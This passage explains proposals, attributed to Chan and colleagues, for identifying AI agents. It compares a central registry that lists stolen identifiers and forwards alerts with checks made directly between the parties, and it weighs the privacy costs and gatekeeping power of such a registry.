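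When an attacker steals a genuine identifier, warnings should go out quickly. Chan and colleagues say that everyone who can access a compromised ID should ideally be told. Until they are, services will keep trusting the thief, and complaints will keep going to the wrong operator. An attacker could also falsely report an identifier as stolen, so the issuer should confirm the theft with the owner through a separate channel.

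### One central body or checks between the parties

A central body can connect minor incidents that each website would dismiss as a nuisance. It also saves a lot of administration, because a thousand operators would need 499,500 agreements to cover every pair but only a thousand to join one system.

Parties could check each other only when they interact, instead of relying on a shared registry. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange IDs before doing business, much as a browser checks a website before opening a secure connection. A bank could ask for proof that a payment agent has its owner's permission, and nobody else would need to know about the interaction. A failure would also do less damage because there would be no central record of activity to steal.

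Some facts are hard for the parties to check alone, such as whether an agent carries hidden instructions from an attacker. Chan and colleagues describe a trusted third party that could examine the agent's history and certify that it contains no such instructions, but the third party would then see everything the agent had done. Local checks also can't warn someone who hasn't yet met the agent.

The case for a large central body is weaker for agents than for satellites. Satellite operators need someone to tell them that two distant spacecraft will meet, whereas many agents meet on a website that can detect the conflict itself. A central body could therefore only need to keep operators' contact details, list stolen identifiers and forward alerts. If the sender encrypted each alert for its recipient, the body's staff could forward it without reading it. They would still learn who was contacting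 whom, and they would miss patterns that can be found only by reading the alerts.

Even this small body would have power, because an operator it removed from its list might lose access to every service that relies on the list. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, people may have to choose a deployer that keeps excessive records or doesn't support their language. They suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for riskier services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Someone whose agent only reads public web pages could then stay out of the registry.
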